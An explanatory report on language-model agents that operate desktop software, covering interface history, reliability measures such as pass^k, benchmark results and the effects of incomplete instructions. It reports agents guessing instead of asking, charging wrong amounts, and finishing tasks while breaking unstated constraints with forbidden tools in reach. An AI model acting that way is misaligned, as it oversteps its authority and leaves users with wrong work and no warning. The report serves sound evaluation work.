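# Language-model agents that operate software from written instructions: reliability, oversight, responsibility for errors, and the price of operating skill

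## What these agents are and how they differ from a graphical interface

A language-model agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can take a series of actions in applications towards a goal that a person gave it in words. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can complete a form, move a file or send a message. Most people operate software through a graphical interface, the windows, menus and buttons that became standard on personal computers in the 1980s. With an agent, a request in ordinary language replaces most of that work. This saves effort, but it also removes some protections that users of graphical interfaces had, mostly without noticing them.

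Suppose an office worker has to enter a folder of 40 supplier invoices into an accounting program and prepare the payments. At three minutes per invoice, this takes two hours by hand. The worker could instead type one sentence to an agent: "Enter the invoices in this folder and prepare the payments."

### The loop and its parts

The agent then works in a cycle, which *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes for agents that work through the screen. The agent reads the screen with a model that can interpret images, generates a command that serves the user's objective, and passes the command to a controller that imitates human input. For the first invoice, a screenshot shows the accounting program's start page, the model outputs a click on "New bill", and the controller performs the click. The next screenshot shows an empty form, and the model outputs the supplier's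 name. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final report instead of another action. A run is one such attempt, from instruction to report.

The system has three parts. The model chooses the actions. The harness, the program around the model, shows it the state of the computer, carries out its actions and enforces limits, such as which programs it may use. The applications are the ones the office already had. On a Mac, OpenAI's harness asks the user for the Screen Recording permission to capture the display and the Accessibility permission to work the controls.

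The division of work between model and harness is changing. *OpenGCUA* (2026), a project for open-source agents, lets the model make some decisions that a harness would otherwise fix by rule, such as when to look at the screen. It also lets the model write a short program that combines mouse clicks and typed commands with loops and conditions, so that many operations can run without calling the model each time. For the invoices, the model could write one program to process all 40 files. This would be fast, but a mistaken rule in the program, such as taking the due date from the wrong line, would affect every entry.

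An agent can act on an application through three channels. It can click and type on the screen as a person does, which works with almost any program that has a window. It can issue typed commands, or scripts made of them, which the computer executes directly. Or it can use a programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that an application accepts from other programs, such as "create bill" with a supplier, a date and an amount. The choice of channel affects safety as well as speed. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, names restricted scope as the main advantage of APIs.

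An agent can take hundreds of actions in a single run. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, presents a test of 108 office and professional tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, close to the two hours of the invoice job. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, none of which a user sees by reading only the final report.

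### The main products in late 2026

OpenAI sells its agent as ChatGPT Work. According to the July announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the agent reaches mail, chat and storage services through plugins, visits websites in a built-in browser, and uses a feature called Computer Use to click, type and move files in the background across the user's desktop programs. Codex, which began as the company's agent for programmers, is now in the same desktop application.

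Anthropic's counterpart is Claude Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, it first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack), then a browser, and only then the screen, which is slower and more prone to error. Microsoft offers Copilot Cowork for an organization's existing enterprise software and describes the division of labour as "the human states the goal, the agent does the work". GitHub (2026), a Microsoft subsidiary, added computer use to its own Copilot in October as a public preview. The feature is meant partly for old programs that have neither an API nor a command line, and GitHub demonstrates it with an expense report. There are also open-source competitors, and *OSWORLD 2.0* names OpenClaw as an example.

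### What a graphical interface does for safety

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term direct manipulation in 1982 for the principle behind the interfaces that people liked using. His later formulation, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), has three properties. The objects and actions of interest stay visible. The user acts by physical movement or labeled buttons instead of complex syntax. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and the user sees their effects immediately.

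In his 1983 article *Direct Manipulation*, Shneiderman's favourite illustration is driving. A driver who wants to go left turns the wheel left, watches the scene change and corrects. Shneiderman asks the reader to imagine steering instead by typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then typing another command to find out where the car is. He thought many office programs of the time worked at about that level. The article also cites a finding by Roberts that people using full-screen text editors needed half the time of people using editors that showed one line at a time.

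Shneiderman's case was mostly about ease and mastery, but the same properties also prevent errors, as the accounting program's entry form shows. The form displays what the worker can do, with a button for saving a bill but none for deleting the supplier. It also restricts what the worker can enter, since the date field rejects 31 February and the supplier field offers only existing suppliers. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) note in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* that nobody can "point at a nonexistent object". After each save, the new bill appears in the list, where a total with an extra zero stands out. The worker has made every entry personally, so there is never a question about who chose the account or the amount.

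These protections have gaps. The form will accept 1,980 typed in place of 1,890. Hutchins and colleagues, though sympathetic to direct manipulation, observed that it leaves precision to the user, and that a repetitive operation is "probably best done via a script", a written description of the steps that a computer then carries out. Entering forty invoices is a repetitive operation, so the example does not show the graphical interface at its best. Two hours of near-identical form-filling is also dull, which is a fair reason to want it done another way.

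When an agent fills in the same form through the screen, the restrictions on input still apply, and the date field still rejects 31 February. When it uses an API instead, they apply only if the application's maker built the same checks into the API. The feedback now goes to the model, so the worker doesn't see each bill appear unless they watch. Authorship changes most, because the worker wrote one sentence and the agent chose the several hundred entries that followed from it.

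### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist and the third author of the 1985 paper, described two gulfs that any interface must help its user cross. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goal and the actions the system requires to reach it. The gulf of evaluation lies between the system's state and the person's judgement of whether it meets the goal. Hutchins and colleagues measure both by mental effort. Their example is an operator who wants to control how fast a tank fills. If the gauge shows only the current water level, the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate mentally. A gauge that shows the rate narrows the gulf of evaluation without changing the tank or the task.

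An agent narrows the gulf of execution a great deal. A worker who knows what a paid invoice is does not need to know which menu holds the payment run. Hutchins and colleagues thought this kind of gain involved a trade-off, because a command language close to its users' own terms would either cover a small domain or grow until nobody could learn it all. Ordinary language avoids most of that trade-off, since users already know it and it covers everything an office does.

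Some of the gulf remains, however. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' control, draws on work by Subramonyam and colleagues to argue that the difficulty now lies largely in "envisioning" how the system will interpret a request. For example, "Prepare the payments" might mean drafting them for someone's signature or scheduling them for their due dates. The worker knows which one they mean and may not notice that the instruction is ambiguous.

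An agent can widen the gulf of evaluation. A worker who enters 40 invoices by hand glances at each one after saving it. With an agent, the worker checks all 40 at the end, starting from the agent's description of what it did. Hutchins and colleagues distinguished interfaces built as a world, in which the user acts on the objects, from interfaces built as a conversation, in which the user and the system exchange statements about objects the user can't see. They noted that a list of files in a conversational system is only a list of names, and doing something to a name does nothing to the file. The agent's closing line, "All 40 invoices entered", is likewise only a statement about the ledger, and the worker would have to look at the ledger to find out whether it is true.

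An agent can also tell a worker what they want to know more directly than a graphical interface does. It could list the three invoices whose totals disagree with the purchase orders, which is closer to what the worker wants to know than any screen in the accounting program. The list helps if the worker has grounds to trust it, but more text does not help by itself. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use Operator and Manus, two agents on the market in 2025. The participants mostly completed their deliberately simple tasks, but they met five recurring obstacles, including an overwhelming volume of communication from the agents and agents that presumed trust before they had established any credibility.

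### How each interface treats an incomplete instruction

The command line is an older way of operating a computer with words, in which the user types instructions in a fixed syntax. Shneiderman disliked it with good reason, because commands such as UP 6 were hard to remember and mistakes in them were frustrating. But if a command is malformed, the command line rejects it, prints an error and normally changes nothing. This safeguard covers only the form of a command, so a correctly typed command to delete the wrong folder still runs.

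An agent rarely rejects a request as malformed; it usually finds some interpretation and acts on it. Suppose that invoice 17 comes from "Hartmann" and the accounting program lists two suppliers, Hartmann GmbH and Hartmann Logistik GmbH. A worker using the graphical interface sees both names in the supplier list and has to stop and check. At a command line, an import that requires a supplier code fails on row 17 with an error message. An agent may ask which Hartmann is meant, or it may pick one, perhaps sensibly, from the address on the invoice and go on to invoice 18. If it picks the wrong one, the entry is a silent error. The form is complete, the totals add up, and no warning appears.

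There is evidence that agents tend to guess when instructions are unclear. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes tasks with missing or conflicting information and a simulated user who can answer questions. Its analysis of failed runs lists guessing instead of asking among the main causes, along with skipped verification. The test used models of the generation of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the frequency of guessing will have changed, but any reader, human or machine, can still fill a gap in written instructions incorrectly.

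### The debate of 1997

Researchers argued about most of this long before the technology worked. The magazine article *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) excerpts debates between Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences in 1997. Maes's agents were programs that learned a user's habits and acted on them unprompted, and most did not handle ordinary language. One of them, Kasbah, comes close to delegation in today's sense, because a user could tell it to sell a second-hand CD for $12, go no lower than $9, and take up to two months.

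Maes's best argument was that people delegate when work becomes too much for them. Computers now connected people to a vast and changing network, users had less training than before, and designers could not keep adding sliders and buttons. Better interfaces would not remove the need to delegate, because people do not want to do some tasks at all. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still would not fix it. She would tell a mechanic what was wrong and give up control over the details, provided that the job came out more or less right. She did not want agents to replace good interfaces, and she insisted that users must be able to bypass the agent.

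Shneiderman's best argument was that people accept responsibility for a result when they can predict what their actions will do and see what they have done. He argued that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents blurs that responsibility and encourages people to think the computer is responsible, when either programmers or operators cause computer failures. Operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms also switch off automation when they are unsure what it will do, sometimes just when it could have helped. He complained that the agent designs of the day rarely let the user monitor the agent's performance.

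Maes was more accurate about what was feasible. Shneiderman considered natural-language interaction a failure because several database and spreadsheet products that used it had disappeared from the market, a judgement that language models have overturned. His demand for supervision has held up better. ChatGPT Work lets the user follow its progress and approve important actions, GitHub's Copilot asks before it takes control of an application, and Microsoft now describes the graphical interface as the place where people review agents' work. Maes and Shneiderman had partly agreed on such an arrangement in 1997, with the agent working "below the table" and a visible, controllable interface on top.

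Maes limited her case to tasks in which an error does little harm, such as suggesting a poor web page. When asked about medical systems and cockpits, she said she had chosen such tasks deliberately, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. A payment to the wrong Hartmann would do more harm. The makers of today's agents disagree on how far this limit still applies. Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview with two of OpenAI's product leads, reports their view that agents can now do anything a person can do with a computer, and lists procurement and financial reconciliation among the business uses. Anthropic strongly advises its customers against using the screen-control feature to manage financial accounts, and trains Claude to avoid transferring funds.

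## Measuring whether the agent is reliable enough for the task

Agent makers disagree about whether an agent should work in financial accounts, so an office that wants to hand its invoices to one needs to measure the agent's reliability itself. Makers usually publish the success rate, which is the share of single runs that end correctly, averaged over tasks. This figure is reasonable for comparing models, but it does not show whether an agent that entered this month's invoices correctly will also enter next month's correctly.

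### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each have a success rate of 80%. One has an 80% chance of succeeding on every attempt at any task, while the other always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Running each task once would not distinguish them. Most offices would prefer the second agent, because after a few trials the staff would know which tasks to do themselves.

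Pass^k is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. It distinguishes an erratic agent from a predictable one with the same average success rate. If the erratic agent has an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each run of any task, its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If the predictable agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^5 is still 80%.

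To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and calculates:

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the task contributes 0.6 to pass^2. The formula gives the ordinary success rate when k = 1 and the share of tasks that the agent solved every time when k = n.

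A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can try several times and keep a successful attempt, such as writing code that can be checked with tests. It is a poor measure for bookkeeping, because each failed attempt may leave wrong bills in the ledger.

### What 98% per invoice means for 40 invoices

The same multiplication applies within a single run of the invoice job. Suppose the agent enters each invoice correctly 98% of the time (an invented figure). If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. About 55% of runs would therefore contain at least one mistake, although the average is only 0.8 mistakes per run.

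In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. The agent might misread the date format once and apply the misreading to the whole folder. In the extreme case, all 40 entries are right in 98% of runs and all 40 are wrong in the other 2%. The accuracy per invoice is still 98%, but the chance of a perfect batch is also 98%. Errors might instead be concentrated in one invoice. If 39 invoices always come out right and the Hartmann invoice comes out right only one time in five, the average accuracy is again 98%, but the chance of a perfect batch is 20%.

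Those two cases are the extremes. If errors average 2% per invoice, the chance that the whole batch is right can be anywhere from 20% to 98%, depending on the pattern of errors, so the rate per invoice is a weak guide to the batch. Which checks work also depends on the pattern. Checking any three entries would reveal the misread date format, but three entries picked at random would include the Hartmann invoice only 7.5% of the time.

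### Repeated runs of the same task

Real agents fall between the erratic agent and the predictable one. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (April 2026) tested agents repeatedly on the same tasks from OSWorld, a collection of short tasks in real desktop programs. OpenAI's GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. It therefore solved about 36% of the tasks on all ten attempts, 42% on only some attempts, and 22% on none.

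The drop from 78% to 36% is much smaller than it would have been if the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task. In a three-run measurement from the same paper, GPT-5 had a success rate of 57.6% and a pass^3 of 45.4%. With the same chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would have been 19% and its pass^10 less than 0.5%. Most of the variation in results is therefore between tasks, so an office can learn more from a handful of trial runs on the task in question than from the published average.

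Randomness in the model is a possible cause of the remaining inconsistency, but removing it helped only two of the three models tested. A language model normally picks each next word at random, weighted by probability, so two runs can diverge from the first step. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three smaller open models always take the most probable word. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even with this setting, OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of single runs, well above its pass^3 of 18.0%. Also giving the agent a fixed plan recovered most of Qwen's loss but made little further difference to OpenCUA. The researchers suggest that an agent without randomness adapts less well to small differences in execution, which would explain why removing randomness doesn't fully solve the problem.

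The researchers also made cosmetic changes to the screen. For each task, they compared three runs in an unaltered environment with another three, two of which included such changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% and GPT-5's from 45.4% to 41.6%, while that of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, barely moved from its already low 35.7%. The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether such drops could be due to chance. The test takes the number of tasks that stopped being reliable and the number that became reliable, squares the difference, and divides by the sum. Only Claude's loss, a net 20 tasks, was statistically significant. The effect is modest, but it matters in an office, where program windows change size and vendors move buttons.

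Plans based on earlier runs helped some agents. The researchers had a program compare an agent's good and bad runs of a task and write a plan for the next attempts. They had already clarified the task instructions, which raised the scores of all three larger models. After two rounds of planning, GPT-5's pass^3 rose further, from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's dropped from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round and then mostly recovered. The researchers suspect that Claude often works through code, whose effects the program could not detect from the screen. The program also had a record of which runs had succeeded, which an office would have only after someone checked the results.

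### Four dimensions of reliability

An office would expect more from a reliable agent than repeated success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow a broader definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, divide it into four dimensions, and measure these with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
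| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on a repeat run? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change a little? | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm does it do when it goes wrong? | Frequency of rule violations; their severity |

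The metrics are meant to exclude capability. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The erratic agent scores 0.36 and the predictable agent scores 1. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because its outcome never varies.

Predictability needs two measures, calibration and discrimination, because an agent's confidence can match its average success rate without showing which cases are likely to fail. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on every invoice and gets 80% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but the worker can't tell which invoices to check. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent gave the success the higher confidence. The Brier score combines both measures,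 using the squared difference between confidence and result.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing and handling files, and on the 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench with no known errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each instruction, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was.

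Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. Agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but several did worse when a request was reworded. Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

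Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. That is discouraging for anyone who wants an agent to pay suppliers.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers deliberately left out safety, which they score as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would score 0.99 on safety, and including that score in the average would make the agent look better than a harmless but inconsistent one. They therefore treat safety as a hard limit that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

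High enough capability largely removes the need to measure repeated success separately. An agent with a success rate of 99.9% has a pass^10 of at least 99%, however its failures are distributed. But the success rate doesn't measure how bad the rare failure is, or whether the agent gives any sign of it. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and relies on a language model to judge safety violations.

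Models newer than any it covers have also come out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives its failure rate as 2.4% on computer tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. That is a large improvement, but on only one dimension and in the maker's own test.

### Short tasks and long ones

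The best-known published scores for agents that operate a computer come from OSWorld-Verified, the maintained version of OSWorld. It has 369 tasks, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site, and testers may skip eight that depend on Google Drive. A typical task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than two applications. The agent either passes or fails each task.

Agents have little room left to improve on this test. In figures that R&D World (2026) collected in June, Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. By August, Intelligence-Indeed Agent led Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) with 90.2%. An office could reasonably conclude from these scores that agents can now use a computer for two-minute tasks.

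The invoice job takes two hours, so *OSWORLD 2.0* is the closer comparison. Its tasks take a person about 48 times as long as those in the original. In one, the agent files an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal. It has to follow a PDF tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through mail and bank records, take account of an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

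The benchmark has two scores, both based on checkpoints such as the right amount in the right field. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the share of checkpoints that the agent meets, with some counting more than others. The strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint. An agent that misses one checkpoint in every task could have a partial score of about 96% and a strict score of zero. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. GPT-5.5 had a strict score of about 13%.

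Epoch AI, a research group, charts the strict score. Steel.dev, a site that collects published results, ranks by the partial score because it separates systems better. That makes sense for tracking progress, but someone who delegates a job mostly cares whether it is finished, and the two scores can rank agents differently. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 achieved in an independent run (73.0% against 68.3%) but a lower strict score (28.3% against 31.4%).

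In the recorded failures, agents usually carried out individual steps well, such as clicking the right button, but lost track of the overall task. Besides guessing and skipping verification, they dropped constraints from the instruction and overlooked messages that arrived while they worked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. On the longest tasks, strict completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high, as one would expect if small omissions accumulate. In the invoice example, an agent might enter 40 bills neatly but forget the instruction to leave out the disputed ones.

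### The newest scores

Scores have risen quickly since June, but model makers have run the benchmark in different ways. The figures below come from Steel.dev's listing in late November 2026. The dates are model release dates, except for Opus 4.8, Muse Spark and Gemini, which have the date of a published listing.

| Model | Date | Partial | Strict | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors, official harness |
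| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, in its own harness |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, offline tasks only, best effort setting |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | 69.2% | – | Google, offline tasks only, own harness, best of three runs |

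Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading probably account for part of Fable 5.1's lead. In Tabbit's copy of Anthropic's release table, Opus 5 has a strict score of 39.6%, eight points higher than in Snorkel AI's run. If Fable 5.1 gained as much from the changes, its strict score under the usual conditions would be closer to 33%. Restricting the test to tasks that work without internet access seems to matter less. Opus 5 scored 70.2% on that subset, according to OpenAI's table, and 70.6% in Anthropic's run of the benchmark. Reporting the best of three runs, as Google did, can only raise the reported score.

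The harness also limits how many steps an agent may take, and this limit can change how agents compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 with a limit of 150 steps. With 500 steps, both scored about 49%. An office that sets a tight step limit may therefore find that its agent performs much worse than the published score suggests.

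Steel.dev had no OSWorld 2.0 entry for the two strongest public models of November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents' Last Exam, another test of multi-step professional work, provides some evidence. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3% on it, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points higher. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI also puts it 5.5 points above Fable 5.2, although Fable's figure excludes nine tasks in which a fallback model took over. The gains are steady, but GPT-6.2 Astra still misses roughly a third of the available marks. The strict scores in the table are also averages over single runs, so the share of long tasks that an agent completes every time must be lower, unless its results never vary between runs.

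### Testing an agent on one's own task

No benchmark contains this office's accounting program, suppliers or habits, so the useful test is the job itself. The worker can take folders of bills from past months, for which the correct entries already exist, and have the agent enter the bills in a practice copy of the program. Before the first run, the worker should write down what counts as correct, because a nearly correct result can look good enough afterwards. Each bill should have the right supplier, amount, due date and account, payments should be prepared but not sent, and nothing else should change.

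Running the agent five times on one folder is a sensible start, because it costs little and will expose an agent that is plainly unsuitable. But five clean runs are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, since the erratic agent, with its 80% success rate, would produce them about a third of the time.

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with n clean runs at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n. This limit is about 26% after ten clean runs (3/n is a rough approximation for small n), 10% after thirty, 5% after sixty and 1% after three hundred. After one failure in n runs, the limit is roughly 4.7/n. A worker who corrects the instruction after a failure has a new set-up to test and has to start counting again.

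A single misreading of the instruction can affect all 40 invoices in a folder, so they are not 40 independent trials. Even if they were, counting invoices instead of folders wouldn't save much work. For a 95% chance that a whole folder is right, the error rate per invoice has to be below about 0.13%, and showing that takes about 2,300 invoices without a mistake, or about 58 folders. Few offices will run that many trials, and a smaller test can rule out a bad agent but can't justify letting an agent pay suppliers unchecked.

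The runs should also differ from one another, because the 3/n limit holds only for conditions like those of the test. The studies suggest rewording the instruction first, since many models had trouble with this in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Cosmetic changes, such as a different window size or a rearranged toolbar, are easy to add. The folder should include awkward cases that occur in real months, such as two suppliers with similar names, a duplicate invoice, and a date in American format. In one or two runs, a colleague could send a relevant message halfway through. If the agent fails, repeating the run with only one of these changes at a time shows which one caused the failure.

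The worker can also record two other things on each run with almost no extra effort. The first is the agent's confidence about each invoice, as reported before anyone checks the entries. If the agent's doubts are mostly about entries that turn out wrong, the worker can later concentrate on the entries it doubts. If not, the worker should ignore its doubts. The second is the worst error, which is kept separate from the number of errors for the same reason that safety is kept out of the average. One payment to the wrong company may be a loss, even though nine misspelled references are only a nuisance.

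The result applies to one combination of model, harness and application, and makers often change the model and harness. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers. An office that tested one folder a week would not finish thirty runs before the agent changed. But the office can keep the practice folders with their correct entries and rerun a few after every update.

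## Writing the instruction and settling what it leaves open

A worker who tests an agent on old invoices has to write down what counts as correct. The instruction "Enter the invoices in this folder and prepare the payments" leaves most of this out, including which date to record, what to do with an invoice already in the ledger, and when to stop and get help. People rarely notice such omissions when they enter invoices themselves, because the accounting program prompts them for some of the missing information and they supply the rest as they go.

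A worker can't save a bill in an accounting program's entry form without choosing a supplier, a date and an account, and many programs warn about a repeated invoice number. The worker also makes decisions that the form doesn't prompt, such as putting aside a credit note found among the invoices, or giving up after the third error message and calling a colleague. When an agent fills in the form, the worker makes only the decisions that the instruction covers.

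### Facts, preferences and limits of authority

An instruction can leave out a fact, a preference or a limit on the agent's authority. Someone could look up a missing fact. If more than one supplier is called Hartmann, for example, the tax number on invoice 17 may show which one sent it. A missing preference, such as whether to pay on the due date or earlier for a 2% discount, has no right answer until the worker gives one. A missing limit concerns what the agent may do while doing the job, such as whether it can create a record for a new supplier or replace a stored bank account with the one printed on an invoice. An agent can often find a fact by searching and may infer a preference from earlier jobs, but it may have no sign that a limit is missing.

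Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured what happens when instructions have gaps of roughly these kinds. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, along with versions in which the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints were vague or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version in four harnesses, totaling 20,160 runs. The researchers judged every run against the complete version, including rules the agent had never seen.

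| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When an instruction leaves out the goal or the context, the agent usually leaves the work visibly unfinished. Missing context also made runs about 55% longer, measured in the text the model processed, probably because agents searched for and compared possible sources. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. Agents would overstep less often in ordinary work, since the researchers deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. Nor is it fair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it. Even so, the user is left with a finished job and no sign that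 anything went wrong.

Answering the agents' questions would not have helped much when constraints were missing, because the agents seldom asked about them. Nobody answered questions in these runs, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by substituting the results the same agent got with complete instructions. With a missing goal, the estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. With missing constraints, it rose only to 3.2%. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use.

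Vague wording, such as "pay them in the usual way", can be worse than leaving the detail out if someone is available to answer questions. Without answers, agents did better with a vague goal than with a missing one (25.0% against 12.5%), but with answers, they were estimated to do worse (31.6% against 36.6%). In *LHAW*, a test of long tasks with information removed, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly noticed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, while a complete gap sometimes prompted a question.

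### What a clearer instruction is worth

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how much reliability depends on the wording of the task. They gave GPT-5 each instruction and the code that scored the task, and had it spell out anything the code checked that the instruction left unclear. One original instruction was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun from Google Scholar to a spreadsheet. The clarified version specified the file, the profile page, the six columns and their order, and included a step to save the file. The success rate on that task rose from 0% to 100%.

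In another test, a simulated user that knew the scoring criteria told the agent what was wrong with its result after each failure, and the agent could try again up to five times. In comparison runs, the agent had the same number of retries but was told only that it had failed. The table shows pass^3 (success in all three runs).

| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with feedback |
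|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, a clear instruction at the start helped slightly more than five extra attempts without explanation. Kimi gained little from the clearer instruction and a great deal from feedback. But retries alone account for at least half of every model's improvement in the last column, and each retry depends on someone noticing the failure. In an office, the failed attempts might also leave wrong bills behind.

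The clarified instructions contained information that no real user has. Sometimes this information settled an ambiguity in the task. In one of the feedback runs, for example, Kimi was asked to add a "note" to a slide and added a comment, but the task required speaker notes. In other cases the information revealed a quirk of the test. One task asked for five addresses, but its faulty scoring code accepted only three. When the clarified instruction asked for three, the agent succeeded in all three runs instead of none. The gains in the table are therefore probably larger than an office worker could achieve by writing more carefully.

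Rewriting can also make an instruction worse. The researchers had to correct 25 of the 361 clarified instructions by hand, including 20 that had made the task impossible. In one case, the user wanted a picture brightened, but the clarified instruction was to darken it. A worker who has a chatbot improve an instruction should read the result before using it.

Users also have trouble knowing which details an agent needs. In 2025, Shome and colleagues reviewed 102 products marketed as agents and sorted their advertised uses into operating other software, creating documents and providing analysis. They then had 31 people attempt tasks of each kind while thinking aloud. They found that the agents' abilities did not match what users expected, and that the agents communicated too much, presumed users' trust, did not adapt to different ways of working together, and lacked awareness of their own limits.

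A worker who wrongly assumes that the agent knows the firm's payment habits won't write them down, and an agent that doesn't recognize the gap won't ask. The study used simple tasks and agents that are now old, Operator and Manus, so it is better evidence of the kinds of misunderstanding that occur than of how common they are in late 2026.

### When the agent should ask

No instruction covers everything, so the agent will sometimes have to choose between asking and guessing. Asking is worth it when the expected cost of a wrong guess is greater than the cost of the interruption:

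ask if p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of interrupting the worker.

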